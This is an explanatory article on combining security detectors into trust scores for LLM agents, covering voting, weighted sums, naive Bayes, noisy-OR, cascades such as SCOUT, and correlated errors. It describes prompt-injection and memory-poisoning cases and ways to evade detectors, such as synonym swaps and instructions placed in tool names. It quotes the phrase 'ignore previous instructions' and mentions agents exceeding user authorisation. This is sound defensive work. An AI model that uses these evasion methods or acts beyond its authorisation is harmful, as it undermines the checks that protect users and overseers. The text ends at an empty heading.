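# Combining Security Signals into a Trust Score for AI Agents: Aggregation Rules, Scalar and Vector Scores, and the Minimum Rule

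## What is a trust score, and what is it computed from?

A trust score is a value that software assigns to a text, tool or proposed action to indicate how safe it is to rely on. The software computes the score from several signals, which are measured facts that bear on safety, such as a classifier's output or the channel through which a text arrived. Trust scores matter most for AI agents, programs in which a large language model reads outside material and acts on it by calling tools, for example to send an email, run a command or move money. *SoK: Trust-Authorization Mismatch in LLM Agent Interactions* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025), a survey of agent security, defines trust as confidence in the agent's state while it runs and in the provenance of its data, meaning the record of where the data came from and what it was derived from.

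Existing systems express the result differently. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) rates skills, which are add-on packages for agents, with a number between 0 and 1. The number combines four signals: who published the skill, what an analysis of its code finds, how widely people use it, and whether it has a history of security incidents. *WebMCP-Phalanx* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) grades the tools that web pages offer to an agent as green, yellow or red. Both systems follow the convention for trust, in which a higher score or better grade means safer.

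Suppose the owner of a small firm uses an assistant built on a language model. The assistant reads her email, a customer database and web pages. It also keeps notes in its own memory from one day to the next, and it can pay invoices. On Monday an email arrives, apparently from the firm's paper supplier, saying that the supplier has changed banks and giving a new account number.

### Content coming in, actions going out

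Here the software around the assistant has to score incoming content (the mail) and an outgoing action (a payment to the new account). The first score should express how far the model may rely on the mail, and the second whether the payment is safe to carry out.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a coding assistant that checks both what it reads and what it does. A detector scans whatever the tools return, such as files and web pages, before the agent reads it, and adds a warning if the text looks like an attempt to hijack the agent. A separate classifier examines the riskier actions before they run. It sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the text the tools return, so a hostile web page cannot influence it directly.

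The two checks cover different failures. An email can look harmless and still lead to a bad payment, and a hostile page can do no harm because the agent ignores it. Memory adds more places to check, since a note the assistant wrote on Monday becomes incoming content when the assistant reads it again on Thursday. *The Price of Safety* (2026), a study of the downsides of memory defences, groups these defences by whether they act when the agent stores an entry, when it retrieves one, or just before an entry affects a decision.

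### Prompt injection and memory poisoning

Prompt injection, a term that dates from 2022, means hiding instructions in content that a model reads in order to redirect what the model does. Greshake (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, described the indirect form, in which the attacker never talks to the model but plants text where an application is likely to fetch it, and demonstrated it against Bing's GPT-4 chat. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, 2025) gives the example of a job applicant who hides an order to approve the application inside a CV. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that this works because a language model receives one run of text and predicts the next token, with no boundary between commands and data like the one a database can enforce. He thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever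 fully fix the vulnerability. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, an entry in a widely used list of security risks, points out that the injected text can be invisible to people as long as the model parses it.

Some hostile content contains no instructions. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) describes an agent that reviews research papers and encounters a claim that leading experts regard the paper as the best in its field. The claim makes the agent's review too favourable. The email about the supplier's new bank also contains no instructions, so a detector that looks for commands would miss it.

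Memory poisoning means planting content in an agent's stored memory so that it takes effect in later sessions. If the assistant saves the attacker's account number on Monday and a genuine invoice arrives on Thursday, it pays the attacker. The usual way of retrieving memories doesn't protect against this, because it ranks entries by their similarity to the current question and never checks trust, as *The Price of Safety* observes. Inspecting the entry may not help much either. According to *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), agents store poisoned entries because they look like valid facts, policies or past experiences.

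How often the attack works depends on what else is in the memory. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tests a medical records assistant whose users share one memory. The attacker posed as an ordinary user and sent queries claiming that one patient's data was now stored under another patient's number. When the memory was otherwise empty, an assistant running on GPT-4o-mini later used the wrong patient's data in 62% of trials. With six legitimate entries already in memory, the rate fell to about 7%. It rose again to 38% when the attacker sent four such queries instead of two and the assistant retrieved ten memories at a time instead of three. The experiment used a single pair of patients and fifty wordings of the attack, so the direction of these effects is more informative than their size.

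### Detectors, error rates and calibration

A detector is a program that examines content or an action for one kind of threat and outputs a flag or a number. The number normally represents the probability of an attack, so unlike a trust score, it is higher when the content or action is less trustworthy.

Imagine that the firm tries out a detector on 480 old mails, of which it knows 40 to be attacks and 440 to be harmless. The detector gives only four different outputs, and the invented counts are these:

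| Detector's output | Attacks | Harmless mails | Share of attacks in the row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 18 | 2 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 8 | 32 | 20% |
| 0.01 | 4 | 396 | 1% |
| All mails | 40 | 440 | 8% |

The threshold is the score at which the system's decision changes. If the system holds back every mail that scores 0.5 or more, it stops 28 of the 40 attacks and 12 of the 440 harmless mails. The true positive rate, the share of attacks that the detector flags, is then 70%. The false positive rate, the share of harmless items that it flags, is just under 3%. With a threshold of 0.2, the same detector catches eight more attacks but delays 32 more harmless mails, which raises the rates to 90% and 10%.

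A detector is calibrated when its stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. The invented detector is calibrated. For example, of the 40 mails with an output of 0.2, eight are attacks, or one in five. A detector can separate attacks from harmless mail quite well without being calibrated. If the programmer relabelled the four outputs as 0.99, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, a suitably moved threshold would stop the same mails, but nobody could read the outputs as probabilities any more. Calibration also depends on the proportion of attacks in the mail. If only 4 attacks arrived for every 440 harmless mails, rather than 40 attacks, both error rates would stay the same, but only about one in forty of the mails with an output of 0.2 would be an attack.

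Anthropic reports the same trade-off between the two kinds of error for its two-stage action classifier. On 10,000 real tool calls by employees, the fast first stage blocked 8.5% of the harmless actions. A slower second stage, which re-examines only what the first one flagged, reduced that to 0.4%. But on 52 real cases in which an overeager agent had gone beyond what the user authorised, adding the second stage raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17%. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval around that 17% runs from roughly 9% to 30%. None of the 52 cases involved prompt injection. On 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out, the full classifier missed 5.7%.

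The defence that Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues built for the medical assistant produced badly calibrated trust scores. It gave each candidate memory a score between 0 and 1, based on several checks on the safety of the generated code, the relevance of the answer and known poisoning phrases, and stored only entries with a high score. In a run with Gemini-2.0-Flash as both the agent and its guard, 82 of 151 candidates received a perfect 1.0, and 54 of those 82 were attacks. Every rejected entry had scored 0.4 or less, so moving the threshold anywhere between 0.4 and 1 would not have changed which entries were stored. With GPT-4o-mini in both roles, the defence rejected all 23 candidates, including harmless ones.

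### Signals that the attacker can write

Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues attribute the failure to well-phrased attacks. The model could assign full confidence to a poisoned entry if it came with a plausible justification. This suggests sorting signals by whether an attacker could change them by choosing different words, a distinction that matters more for a trust score than the accuracy of any single detector.

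Content signals include classifier outputs, matches against lists of suspicious patterns, and the verdict of a language model that acts as a judge. Pattern lists take the least computation and are the easiest to evade. David C warns against relying on a filter for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", since an attacker can reword the same request in endless ways. A model judge handles rewording better, but it has to read the hostile text, so it is also vulnerable to injection. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) describes a defence that limits this exposure by consulting the judge on only 3.1% of action decisions and settling the rest by other means.

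Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, measured how far wording alone can move such a signal. One component of Singh's memory system estimated a claim's reliability from its phrasing, scoring "maybe" and "I think" lower and "confirmed" higher. False claims worded confidently received an average reliability of 0.96, while hedged false claims received 0.25. The test shows that whoever controls the wording controls this signal, so Singh argues that trust cannot ultimately rest on it. The test does not show how often a deployed defence would fail, because Singh wrote both the false claims and the component that scored them, as Singh acknowledges.

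Content signals are still useful. Lee and colleagues used a separate model with no tool access as a filter, which read tool descriptions and outputs before the main agent saw them. The filter blocked all 80 injections in tool descriptions, and only 2 of 80 in tool outputs succeeded. However, an attacker with full knowledge of the filter could get around it by putting the instructions in the tool's name. A measured true positive rate applies to the attacks in the test, and an attacker who can probe the detector will send different ones.

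### Signals that the words cannot change

Provenance signals record facts about a text's origin, such as the channel it came through, a valid digital signature, or a verified author. An attacker can reword an email sent from outside the firm, but this doesn't change where it came from. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design that handles provenance signals and signals from the wording in separate layers. A tagger first gives each piece of content one of five trust levels according to its source, from the system's own instructions down to untrusted material. Pattern filters and a classifier then examine the wording, and the classifier applies stricter thresholds to content from low-trust sources.

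The sender's name at the top of an email is text that the sender typed, so it becomes a provenance signal only once something verifies it. RAND's *Data Provenance*, an entry in a security guide, lists document metadata, digital signatures, hashes and content analysis as ways to check that a document is authentic. These methods differ greatly in strength. Anyone who can edit a file can usually edit its metadata too, but they cannot forge a signature without the key.

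Actions have provenance too. If the assistant proposes a payment, the software can look up where the account number came from. A number from the customer database deserves more trust than one from Monday's mail. *Agent-Sentry* builds on this idea by recording how data moved through an agent's tool calls and treating the resulting pattern as evidence of whether an injection caused an action.

Provenance identifies the channel a text came through but doesn't show whether the text is true. A thief who has taken over the supplier's real mailbox sends mail with every mark of authenticity, while a correct statement on an unknown web page is marked as low trust. In Lee and colleagues' system, the browser issues a credential to any script that registers a tool, and a tool without a credential counts as untrusted. But an advertising script on a shop's page shares the shop's web origin and receives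 a valid credential when it registers a tool. The credential shows that the script has registered a tool but doesn't show who wrote the script. Somebody must also decide how much to trust each channel. In Singh's tests the trust levels were given and correct, which real deployments cannot assume.

### What the designer has to settle

The assistant's software now has three facts about Monday's mail: it came from outside, it has no valid signature, and a detector puts the probability of an attack at only 0.05. The first decision is how to combine them. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* takes a weighted average of its signals, whereas Singh takes the lower of the provenance and content values, so that confident wording can never raise a text above its channel's level. The average might let the mail through because of the detector's 0.05, while Singh's rule would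 not.

The designer must also choose the form of the result. A single number is easy to compare with a threshold, but it doesn't show whether a middling score came from a doubtful channel or from suspicious wording. A few named levels, or separate values for separate questions, keep more of that information but complicate the later decision.

A trust score can be lost when the content changes form. The assistant saves only a one-line note about the mail, "paper supplier: new account number", and on Thursday it copies the number into a payment. Zou and colleagues keep their tags attached to the content as it moves into memory and on to the tools. One strict way to do this is to give the note the lowest trust among its sources. If the note has no tag, the software treats Thursday's payment as based on the firm's own records, when it is based on an unverified mail.

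## How can several detector outputs be combined into one number?

Suppose the firm runs three detectors on every incoming mail. Detector A is a small trained classifier, detector B is a list of suspicious patterns, and detector C is a language model that acts as a judge. Each of them either flags a mail or stays silent. Their invented error rates are these:

| Detector | True positive rate | False positive rate |
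|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 5% |
| B | 60% | 2% |
| C | 90% | 20% |

The detectors' combined performance also depends on how their errors relate. The calculations below assume conditional independence, which means that among attacks, a flag from one detector makes a flag from another neither more nor less likely, and the same holds among harmless mails. Real detectors that read the same text can fail on the same items, and then the true figures differ from the calculated ones. Suppose also that one mail in 1,000 is an attack, so that 100,000 mails contain 100 attacks and 99,900 harmless mails.

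### Voting: any, all, or k of n

The most cautious rule flags a mail if any detector flags it. An attack gets through only if all three detectors miss it, which has a probability of 0.20 × 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.008. The true positive rate is therefore 99.2%. But a harmless mail passes only if none of the three flags it, which has a probability of 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.80 = 0.745. The false positive rate is therefore 25.5%, higher than any single detector's.

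The opposite rule flags an email only if all the detectors flag it. It almost never flags a harmless email, but it misses more than half of the attacks. Rules that require at least k of n detectors to flag the email, such as two of three, fall between these two.

| Rule | True positive rate | False positive rate | Attacks caught, of 100 | Harmless mails flagged, of 99,900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 99.2% | 25.5% | 99 | about 25,500 |
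| Two of three | 87.6% | 1.46% | 88 | about 1,460 |
| All | 43.2% | 0.02% | 43 | about 20 |

The two-of-three rule catches more attacks and flags fewer harmless mails than detector A alone, which catches 80 attacks and flags about 5,000 harmless mails. Combining detectors can therefore reduce both kinds of error at once.

Voting needs no training data beyond what each detector needed to set its threshold. *FIBER* (2026), a paper on detecting machine-written text, uses a majority vote of 14 detectors as a baseline and notes the weakness that every detector counts equally, however reliable it is. *WAInjectBench* (2025) tests majority votes on prompt injections aimed at web agents, with one group of detectors for text and another for images.

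Some properties of voting hold even if the detectors are dependent. The "any" rule catches at least as many attacks as its best detector, and its false positive rate is at most the sum of its detectors' rates, which is 27% here. The "all" rule flags no more harmless items than the detector with the fewest false positives, but it also catches no more attacks than the weakest detector.

### MEMSAD's choice of "any"

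*MEMSAD* (Gowda, 2026) relies on that upper limit to protect an agent's memory. Three detectors examine each new entry before the agent stores it. The first flags entries that lack a watermark, a statistical pattern that the defender's software writes into every legitimate entry. The second, also called MEMSAD, flags entries that are unusually similar to users' recent questions, on the reasoning that a poisoned entry has to resemble a question for the agent to retrieve it. The third compares the entry with 16 fixed probe questions. The software rejects the entry if any of the three flags it.

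Gowda had also tried a weighted sum, with weights of 0.50 for the watermark check, 0.20 for a pattern matcher and 0.30 for the probe comparison, which rejected an entry if the total exceeded 0.50. Gowda prefers the "any" rule for two reasons. First, a proof about the defender's best strategy against an attacker who knows the defence requires it. Second, each detector's false positive rate is at most 1%, so the combined rate stays low, at 4% or less by Gowda's estimate.

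The weights are another reason. If a flag counts as 1 and silence as 0, the total exceeds 0.50, and the entry is rejected, only if the watermark check flags it along with the pattern matcher, the probe comparison, or both. An attack that gets past the watermark check therefore defeats the whole defence, and Gowda warns that this can happen when an agent stores entries automatically.

Gowda tested the "any" rule on a memory of 1,000 synthetic entries with three published attacks, and reports that it caught every poisoned entry and flagged no harmless ones. These figures need some caution because of the results for MINJA, an attack in which the attacker can only send ordinary queries. MINJA gets around the watermark, so Gowda credits the perfect result to the MEMSAD detector. But in the same results, the MEMSAD detector caught only 40% of MINJA's entries and the probe comparison caught 7%,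 so together they could catch at most 47%. In a smaller test with five poisoned entries, the MEMSAD detector caught 80%.

The false positive rate of zero is also hard to reconcile with the results for the individual detectors. Gowda measured a rate of 1% for the probe comparison alone, and an "any" rule flags everything that any of its detectors flags. A combined rate of about 1% is more plausible and would still be low. The tests used only 5 to 15 poisoned entries per attack. When an attacker who knew the MEMSAD detector's settings replaced about four or five words per entry with synonyms, 80% to 100% of the entries evaded that detector.

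### Weighted sums and the Trust Index

A weighted sum multiplies each detector's output by a fixed weight and adds the results. Unlike a vote, it can use graded outputs and give better detectors more influence. It assumes that the outputs share a scale and that a given rise in one output always adds the same amount to the total, whatever the other outputs are.

The weights can come from data or from judgement. *MIPIAD* (2026), which deals with prompt injection in several languages, takes a weighted average of two probabilities, one from a fine-tuned language model and one from a classifier based on word frequencies. It chooses the weight by grid search, which requires labelled examples, but not many, because there is only one weight to set.

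Giri, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy RAG*, set their weights by hand. They work on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches documents and a language model answers from them. Their Trust Index is:

T = 0.40F + 0.35C + 0.25(1 − P)

F measures how strongly the documents support the answer, C measures how well the documents agree with each other, and P is the estimated probability of poisoning. P combines five signals, such as phrases meant to override instructions, odd formatting and contradictions within a document. All the values lie between 0 and 1, and the software flags an answer if T is below 0.5. The team gave F the highest weight because they consider it the most precise component, and P the lowest because its rules of thumb cause false alarms.

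The low weight on P created a problem. P can lower T by at most 0.25, so an answer can pass even when the poison detector is almost certain. This happens when the model ignores a poisoned passage and answers from the sound ones, because F and C then stay high. To prevent it, Giri and colleagues multiply T by a damping factor whenever P exceeds 0.70:

d = 1 − 0.4 × (P − 0.70) / 0.30

The factor falls from 1 at P = 0.70 to 0.6 at P = 1. In the team's example, an answer with T = 0.59 and P = 0.9 has a factor of 0.733, which lowers its score to 0.43, below the threshold. But an answer with the same P still passes if F and C are both 1, because the damping only lowers T from 0.775 to 0.57.

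In the main test, about 15 of 100 samples involved a poisoned document. The plain sum caught two of the 15, and the sum with damping caught six. Neither raised a false alarm. The poison detector, the best of the individual detectors, caught eight on its own but raised two false alarms. The exact weights mattered little, since accuracy stayed between 90% and 91% when the team shifted them by up to 0.10 in 125 combinations.

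Giri and colleagues also report the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which does not depend on a choice of threshold. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen clean sample gets a higher trust score than a randomly chosen poisoned one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The AUC was 0.81 when Llama 3.3 70B wrote the answers, 0.79 with Mistral 7B and 0.73 with Qwen 3.5 35B. The threshold had to change with the model, from 0.71 for Llama to 0.43 for Qwen, because Qwen hedges its answers, which lowers F even when they are correct.

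The results varied much more by type of attack. On the same questions, the index caught every document with an injected instruction but none in which the attacker had only swapped a name or number. Changing the weights can't fix this, because none of the components reacted to the swaps. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, the index reached 73% accuracy, while a system that trusted everything would have reached 85%.

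### Adding up evidence with Bayes' rule

If the detectors are conditionally independent, Bayes' rule gives the right weights, and the result is a probability. The rule is simplest in terms of odds, which are the probability that a mail is an attack divided by the probability that it is harmless. With one attack per 1,000 mails, the odds before any detector runs are 1 to 999. Bayes' rule then gives:

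odds after the outputs = odds before × P(outputs if attack) / P(outputs if harmless)

The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio, which tells how many times more probable the outputs are if the mail is an attack than if it is harmless. Under conditional independence, the probability of several outputs together is the product of their separate probabilities. The likelihood ratio is therefore also a product, with one factor for each detector:

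odds after = odds before × LR(A) × LR(B) × LR(C)

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log odds after = log odds before + log LR(A) + log LR(B) + log LR(C)

This method is called naive Bayes because of the independence assumption. Each factor is a likelihood ratio calculated from the detector's error rates. For A, the ratio is 0.80 / 0.05 = 16 for a flag and 0.20 / 0.95 = 0.21 for no flag. The two values are 30 and 0.41 for B, and 4.5 and 0.125 for C.

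Suppose A and C flag a mail but B does not. The likelihood ratio is 16 × 4.5 × 0.41, or about 29. The odds become 29 to 999, so the probability of an attack is about 2.9%. If all three flag the mail, the ratio is 16 × 30 × 4.5 = 2,160 and the probability is about 68%. Nearly one in three mails flagged by all three detectors is still harmless, because attacks are so rare. Subtracting the probability from 1 gives a trust score of 0.97 for the first mail and 0.32 for the second.

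| Flags from | Likelihood ratio | Probability of attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.011 | 0.001% |
| C only | 0.39 | 0.04% |
| B only | 0.79 | 0.08% |
| A only | 0.82 | 0.08% |
| B and C | 28 | 2.8% |
| A and C | 29 | 2.9% |
| A and B | 60 | 5.7% |
| All three | 2,160 | 68% |

A mail flagged by only one of the three detectors is slightly less suspicious than it was before the detectors ran, when the probability was 0.1%. The "any" rule still flags such mails, and they account for about 24,000 of its 25,500 false alarms. The two-of-three rule does well because it separates weak patterns of flags from strong ones. It makes the same decisions as naive Bayes with any threshold between 0.1% and 2.7%.

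For detectors that only flag or stay silent, the Bayesian sum is a weighted sum. With natural logarithms, changing from silence to a flag adds 4.3 for A and B and 3.6 for C. These weights are nearly equal, which is why simple vote-counting works here. If one detector were much more informative than the others, a vote would ignore that difference.

The method also works with graded outputs. In the firm's earlier trial of a single detector, the detector gave an output of 0.2 for 8 of 40 attacks and 32 of 440 harmless mails. The likelihood ratio of that output is 20% / 7.3%, or about 2.75. Where attacks are much rarer, the starting odds change but the ratio still applies, as long as the detector scores attacks and harmless mails as it did in the trial.

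Naive Bayes needs each detector's error rates, which can come from separate tests, and an estimate of how common attacks are. The hard part is measuring low false positive rates. If B's rate were 1% instead of 2%, its likelihood ratio would double to 60. If a test finds no false alarms, the calculation divides by zero. Gowda's MEMSAD detector raised none in tests on 1,000 harmless entries, and the 95% confidence interval for its false positive rate runs from 0 to 0.4%. For an attack it always catches, the likelihood ratio could be 250 or higher.

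Because the evidence adds up, software can also update the odds step by step as an agent works. *Adversarial Intent is a Latent Variable* (Singh, Pahuja and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to RAG agents at five checkpoints between the user's question and the final answer. An exact calculation is impractical for free text, so a language model keeps a written summary of the reasons for suspicion and revises it at each checkpoint. Across 43,774 attacks, the defence reduced the attack success rate by a factor of 6.5 on average. In tests with poisoned text, removing the summary raised that rate by 26.4 percentage points.

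That result supports accumulating evidence, although the summary isn't a probability and the model doesn't apply the formula. The paper also shows that running one detector at several checkpoints adds nothing if it returns the same verdict each time. Naive Bayes would wrongly count each repetition as new evidence.

### Noisy-OR

Noisy-OR is a graded version of "any". It combines the probabilities of several separate threats:

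P(attack) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)

For example, one detector might estimate a probability of 0.10 that an email contains hidden instructions, a second 0.05 that its link leads to malware, and a third 0.20 that its bank details are false. The probability that at least one of these threats is present is 1 − 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.80, or about 0.32. This calculation assumes that the threats occur independently and that any one of them makes the email dangerous. It also needs calibrated probabilities, so each detector requires its own labelled test data, but the detectors can be calibrated on different items.

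Noisy-OR is wrong for detectors that estimate the same threat. By Bayes' rule, when the other detectors' outputs are unknown, a flag from A means a 1.6% probability of attack, a flag from B means 2.9%, and a flag from C means 0.45%. Noisy-OR combines these into 4.9%, while naive Bayes gives 68% for the same three flags. The results differ because noisy-OR treats the flags as three small, unrelated risks, whereas naive Bayes treats them as evidence of the same event.

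With noisy-OR, detectors that find nothing wrong also cannot lower the combined score, which is never below the highest input. Small values accumulate, so twenty detectors that each output 0.02 produce a combined score of 0.33. A system that keeps adding detectors under this rule will therefore flag more and more harmless mail unless it raises its threshold.

The same formula describes repeated exposure to one threat. Gowda found that the agent retrieved a poisoned MINJA entry for 14% of the relevant questions. If retrievals are independent and each session contains five such questions, the probability of at least one retrieval passes 90% in the fourth session.

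### Trained combiners

Another option is to learn the combination from labelled examples. *MultiHaluDet* (2026), a system that detects false statements by language models, does this with logistic regression. It converts each classifier's probability p into log odds, ℓ = log(p / (1 − p)), and computes:

combined probability = σ(β₀ + β₁ℓ₁ + … + βₘℓₘ)

The function σ turns log odds back into a probability. Training sets the coefficients β so that the combined probabilities fit the labels as closely as possible.

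Naive Bayes is the special case of this formula in which every detector's coefficient is 1 and β₀ subtracts the base rate's log odds m − 1 times. The subtraction is needed because each calibrated output already includes the base rate of attacks, so adding up m outputs counts it m times. Training can instead give a low coefficient to a detector that mostly repeats another one, and shrink the output of an overconfident detector. Logistic regression is therefore less affected than naive Bayes when the independence assumption fails.

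Fitting the combiner takes more data, because every detector must run on the same labelled items, and those items must include enough attacks. None of the detectors should have been trained on these items, because a detector that has memorised them will look more reliable than it is. *MultiHaluDet* therefore fits its combiner on held-out predictions. If half the training items are attacks but only one in 1,000 real emails is, the combined probabilities will be far too high. Lowering the intercept β₀ by about 6.9, the difference in log odds, corrects this.

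Tree-based combiners can learn rules that no weighted sum can express, such as that a flag from A matters only when C raises no flag. *MIPIAD* tries both logistic regression and gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes combining detectors of hidden backdoors in AI models with random forests, which average the results of many decision trees. Forests that used several teams' detectors made better predictions than forests limited to one team's.

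In one round of that programme, five selected detectors from three teams did almost as well as the full set. Their cross-entropy, which penalises confident errors and is better when lower, was 0.149, compared with 0.148 for the full set. In a later round with only seven eligible detectors, using all seven occasionally produced a poor classifier, and using four seemed to prevent this. Both results suggest that a few different detectors are more useful than many similar ones.

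### Cascades and SCOUT

The rules so far require running every detector on every item, which is slow when one detector is a large language model. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Send a SCOUT First*, put one call to such a model at around 1.5 seconds, while a pattern scanner takes well under a millisecond. A cascade runs the fast detectors first and the slow ones only when the fast ones give inconclusive results.

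A cascade's effect on the error rates depends on which items the first detector passes on. Suppose the firm runs A on every mail, sends only the flagged ones to C, and blocks those that C also flags. This is the "all" rule for A and C, which catches 72% of attacks and blocks 1% of harmless mails, but C processes only about 5% of the mail. Anthropic's two-stage action classifier has the same structure, which explains why its second stage reduced false alarms and let more dangerous actions through. If A instead blocked what it flagged and sent everything else to C, the result would be the "any" rule, and C would have to process nearly all the mail.

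If a detector gives graded scores, a cascade can decide the cases with very high or very low scores and pass the rest to the next detector. Gowda proposes a cascade for memory entries in which the MEMSAD detector would handle most entries in under a millisecond each, and GPT-4o-mini, which takes 1.2 seconds, would read only the borderline ones. GPT-4o-mini made no mistakes in Gowda's tests, but the poisoned entries contained blatant commands, such as an order to override all safety checks.

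Zhang and colleagues object that a fixed cascade repeats the first detector's mistakes wherever that detector is confident. They also found that the best detector depends on the type of attack. GPT-4o missed 21% of attacks that misused an agent's tools, while a much smaller classifier missed none. On attacks hidden in complex documents, GPT-4o missed 14% and the small classifier missed 36%.

The SCOUT system chooses detectors separately for each input. Beforehand, it runs every detector on 400 labelled examples and stores the verdicts and running times. For a new input, SCOUT retrieves the ten stored examples with the most similar structure. A small language model reads the records of the nearest ones and predicts, for each detector, whether it will classify the new input correctly and how long it will take.

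SCOUT then runs the cheap detectors that it predicts will be right and takes a weighted vote. Each detector's weight depends on its accuracy both on the ten similar examples and on all 400. SCOUT accepts the vote if the weighted agreement reaches a threshold, or if the small model doesn't predict that the expensive judge will be right. Otherwise, it sends the input to the judge. If SCOUT predicts that none of the cheap detectors will be right, it sends the input straight to the judge.

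The team tested SCOUT on 255 attacks and 195 harmless items, with GPT-4o as the judge:

| Method | Attacks missed | Harmless items passed | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o on every item | 11.8% | 97.9% | 656 s |
| Majority vote of cheap detectors | 25.1% | 71.8% | 26 s |
| Cascade without the predictor | 9.0% | 93.3% | 463 s |
| SCOUT | 6.3% | 92.8% | 395 s |

Compared with GPT-4o alone, SCOUT missed 46% fewer attacks and took 40% less time, but it held up 14 harmless items where GPT-4o held up four. Most of the improvement over a majority vote comes from the judge, since the cascade cuts missed attacks from 64 to 23 even without the predictor. Choosing detectors for each input lowers that to 16. Weighting the votes by each detector's overall accuracy, without a judge, gave the same result as an unweighted majority.

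These figures probably overstate SCOUT's performance a little, because Zhang and colleagues chose the threshold for this comparison using results on the same 450 items. They then ran SCOUT with unchanged settings on three other benchmarks, with each of two judges. It was faster than the judge alone in all six combinations and missed fewer attacks in five. In the sixth, which paired GPT-4o with a benchmark of conflicting instructions, SCOUT missed 13.8% of attacks, compared with 0.8% for GPT-4o alone, although SCOUT let far more harmless items through.

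The team also trained a small language model to label attacks without using any detectors. It reached 97% accuracy on the 450 items, better than SCOUT, but caught only 25% to 47% of the attacks on the other benchmarks. Adding detectors to SCOUT's pool didn't reliably help. With two more, SCOUT passed more harmless items but missed 10.2% of the attacks instead of 6.3%. None of the tests included an attacker who tries to mislead the predictor, for example by making an attack resemble the stored examples on which a weak detector happened to be right.

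## What goes wrong when the detectors are dependent or badly calibrated?

Naive Bayes treats every detector's output as new evidence, even if one detector merely repeats another. Suppose the firm adds a second classifier that turns out to be detector A under another brand name. Whenever A flags a mail, so does the copy. A's flag, with its likelihood ratio of 16, raises the probability of attack from 0.1% to about 1.6%. The copy's flag adds no evidence, so the probability should stay there. But the formula multiplies by 16 again:

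odds after = 1/999 × 16 × 16 = 256/999

This is a probability of about 20%. A third copy would raise it to 80%, although the extra copies add no information about the mail. Double counting can also make mail look too safe. When A raises no flag, the likelihood ratio is 0.21, and counting it twice makes the mail look almost five times safer than the evidence supports.

### Shared misses and shared false alarms

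Most detectors overlap only in part, and a correlation expresses how much. For each attack in a test, write 1 if a detector misses it and 0 if it catches it. The correlation r between two detectors' lists is 0 if their misses are independent and 1 if they miss exactly the same attacks. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact rate at which attacks get past both detectors, where p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates:

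P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two detectors each miss 20% of attacks and their misses have correlation r, the fraction of attacks that gets past both is 0.04 + 0.16r. That is 4% when r = 0 and 12% when r = 0.5. At r = 0.5, the second detector is still useful, since 20% would get through without it, but a firm that multiplied the two miss rates would let in three times as many attacks as it expected. Detectors A, B and C together miss 0.8% of attacks if they are independent. If their misses overlapped as much as possible, they would miss 10%, which is C's own miss rate.

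The same formula holds for false alarms, where even a small correlation matters a great deal. Suppose another detector, D, has the same error rates as A, so each flags 80% of attacks and 5% of harmless mails. If they are independent, they both flag only 0.25% of harmless mails, which is why a double flag counts as such strong evidence. A correlation of 0.1 nearly triples that share:

| Correlation of errors | Both flag, of attacks | Both flag, of harmless mails | Likelihood ratio | Probability of attack |
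|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 0.25% | 256 | 20% |
| 0.1 | 66% | 0.73% | 90 | 8.3% |
| 0.5 | 72% | 2.6% | 27 | 2.7% |
| 1 | 80% | 5% | 16 | 1.6% |

### Why detectors err together

Developers often train detectors on the same public collections of attacks and build them on the same base models. The injection classifiers from ProtectAI and Deepset, for example, are both built on the language model DeBERTa-v3. Detectors that read the same text can also react to the same surface cues, such as a threatening phrase. Some attacks are harder to recognise than others, whatever the detector's design.

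Language models used as judges have this problem too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. In a second dataset, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture shared wrong answers more often. More accurate models did too, even when they came from different developers. A firm that uses the best models from two companies as its judges may therefore still get similar mistakes.

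Voting becomes less accurate when many models make the same error. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. If errors were independent, a majority vote of 15 models that were each right 80% of the time would be right on more than 99% of questions.

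The overlap varies a lot from pair to pair. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reports results for four pairs of models on difficult science questions. When at least one model was wrong, both gave the same wrong answer 46.5% of the time in one pair and 2.1% in another. A firm therefore has to measure how often the detectors it actually uses are wrong about the same mail. Unlike the paper, it doesn't need to check whether the wrong answers match, because a detector that only flags or stays silent has one possible wrong verdict on each mail.

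Zhang and colleagues mapped which inputs each of SCOUT's injection detectors got wrong. The errors clustered in certain kinds of input, but the detectors did not all fail on the same inputs. Some missed attacks in long structured documents, while another raised false alarms on many kinds of harmless input. Misses were most concentrated in one category of hidden attacks. The language-model judge made fewer errors, and they were more scattered.

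### What seven safeguards had in common

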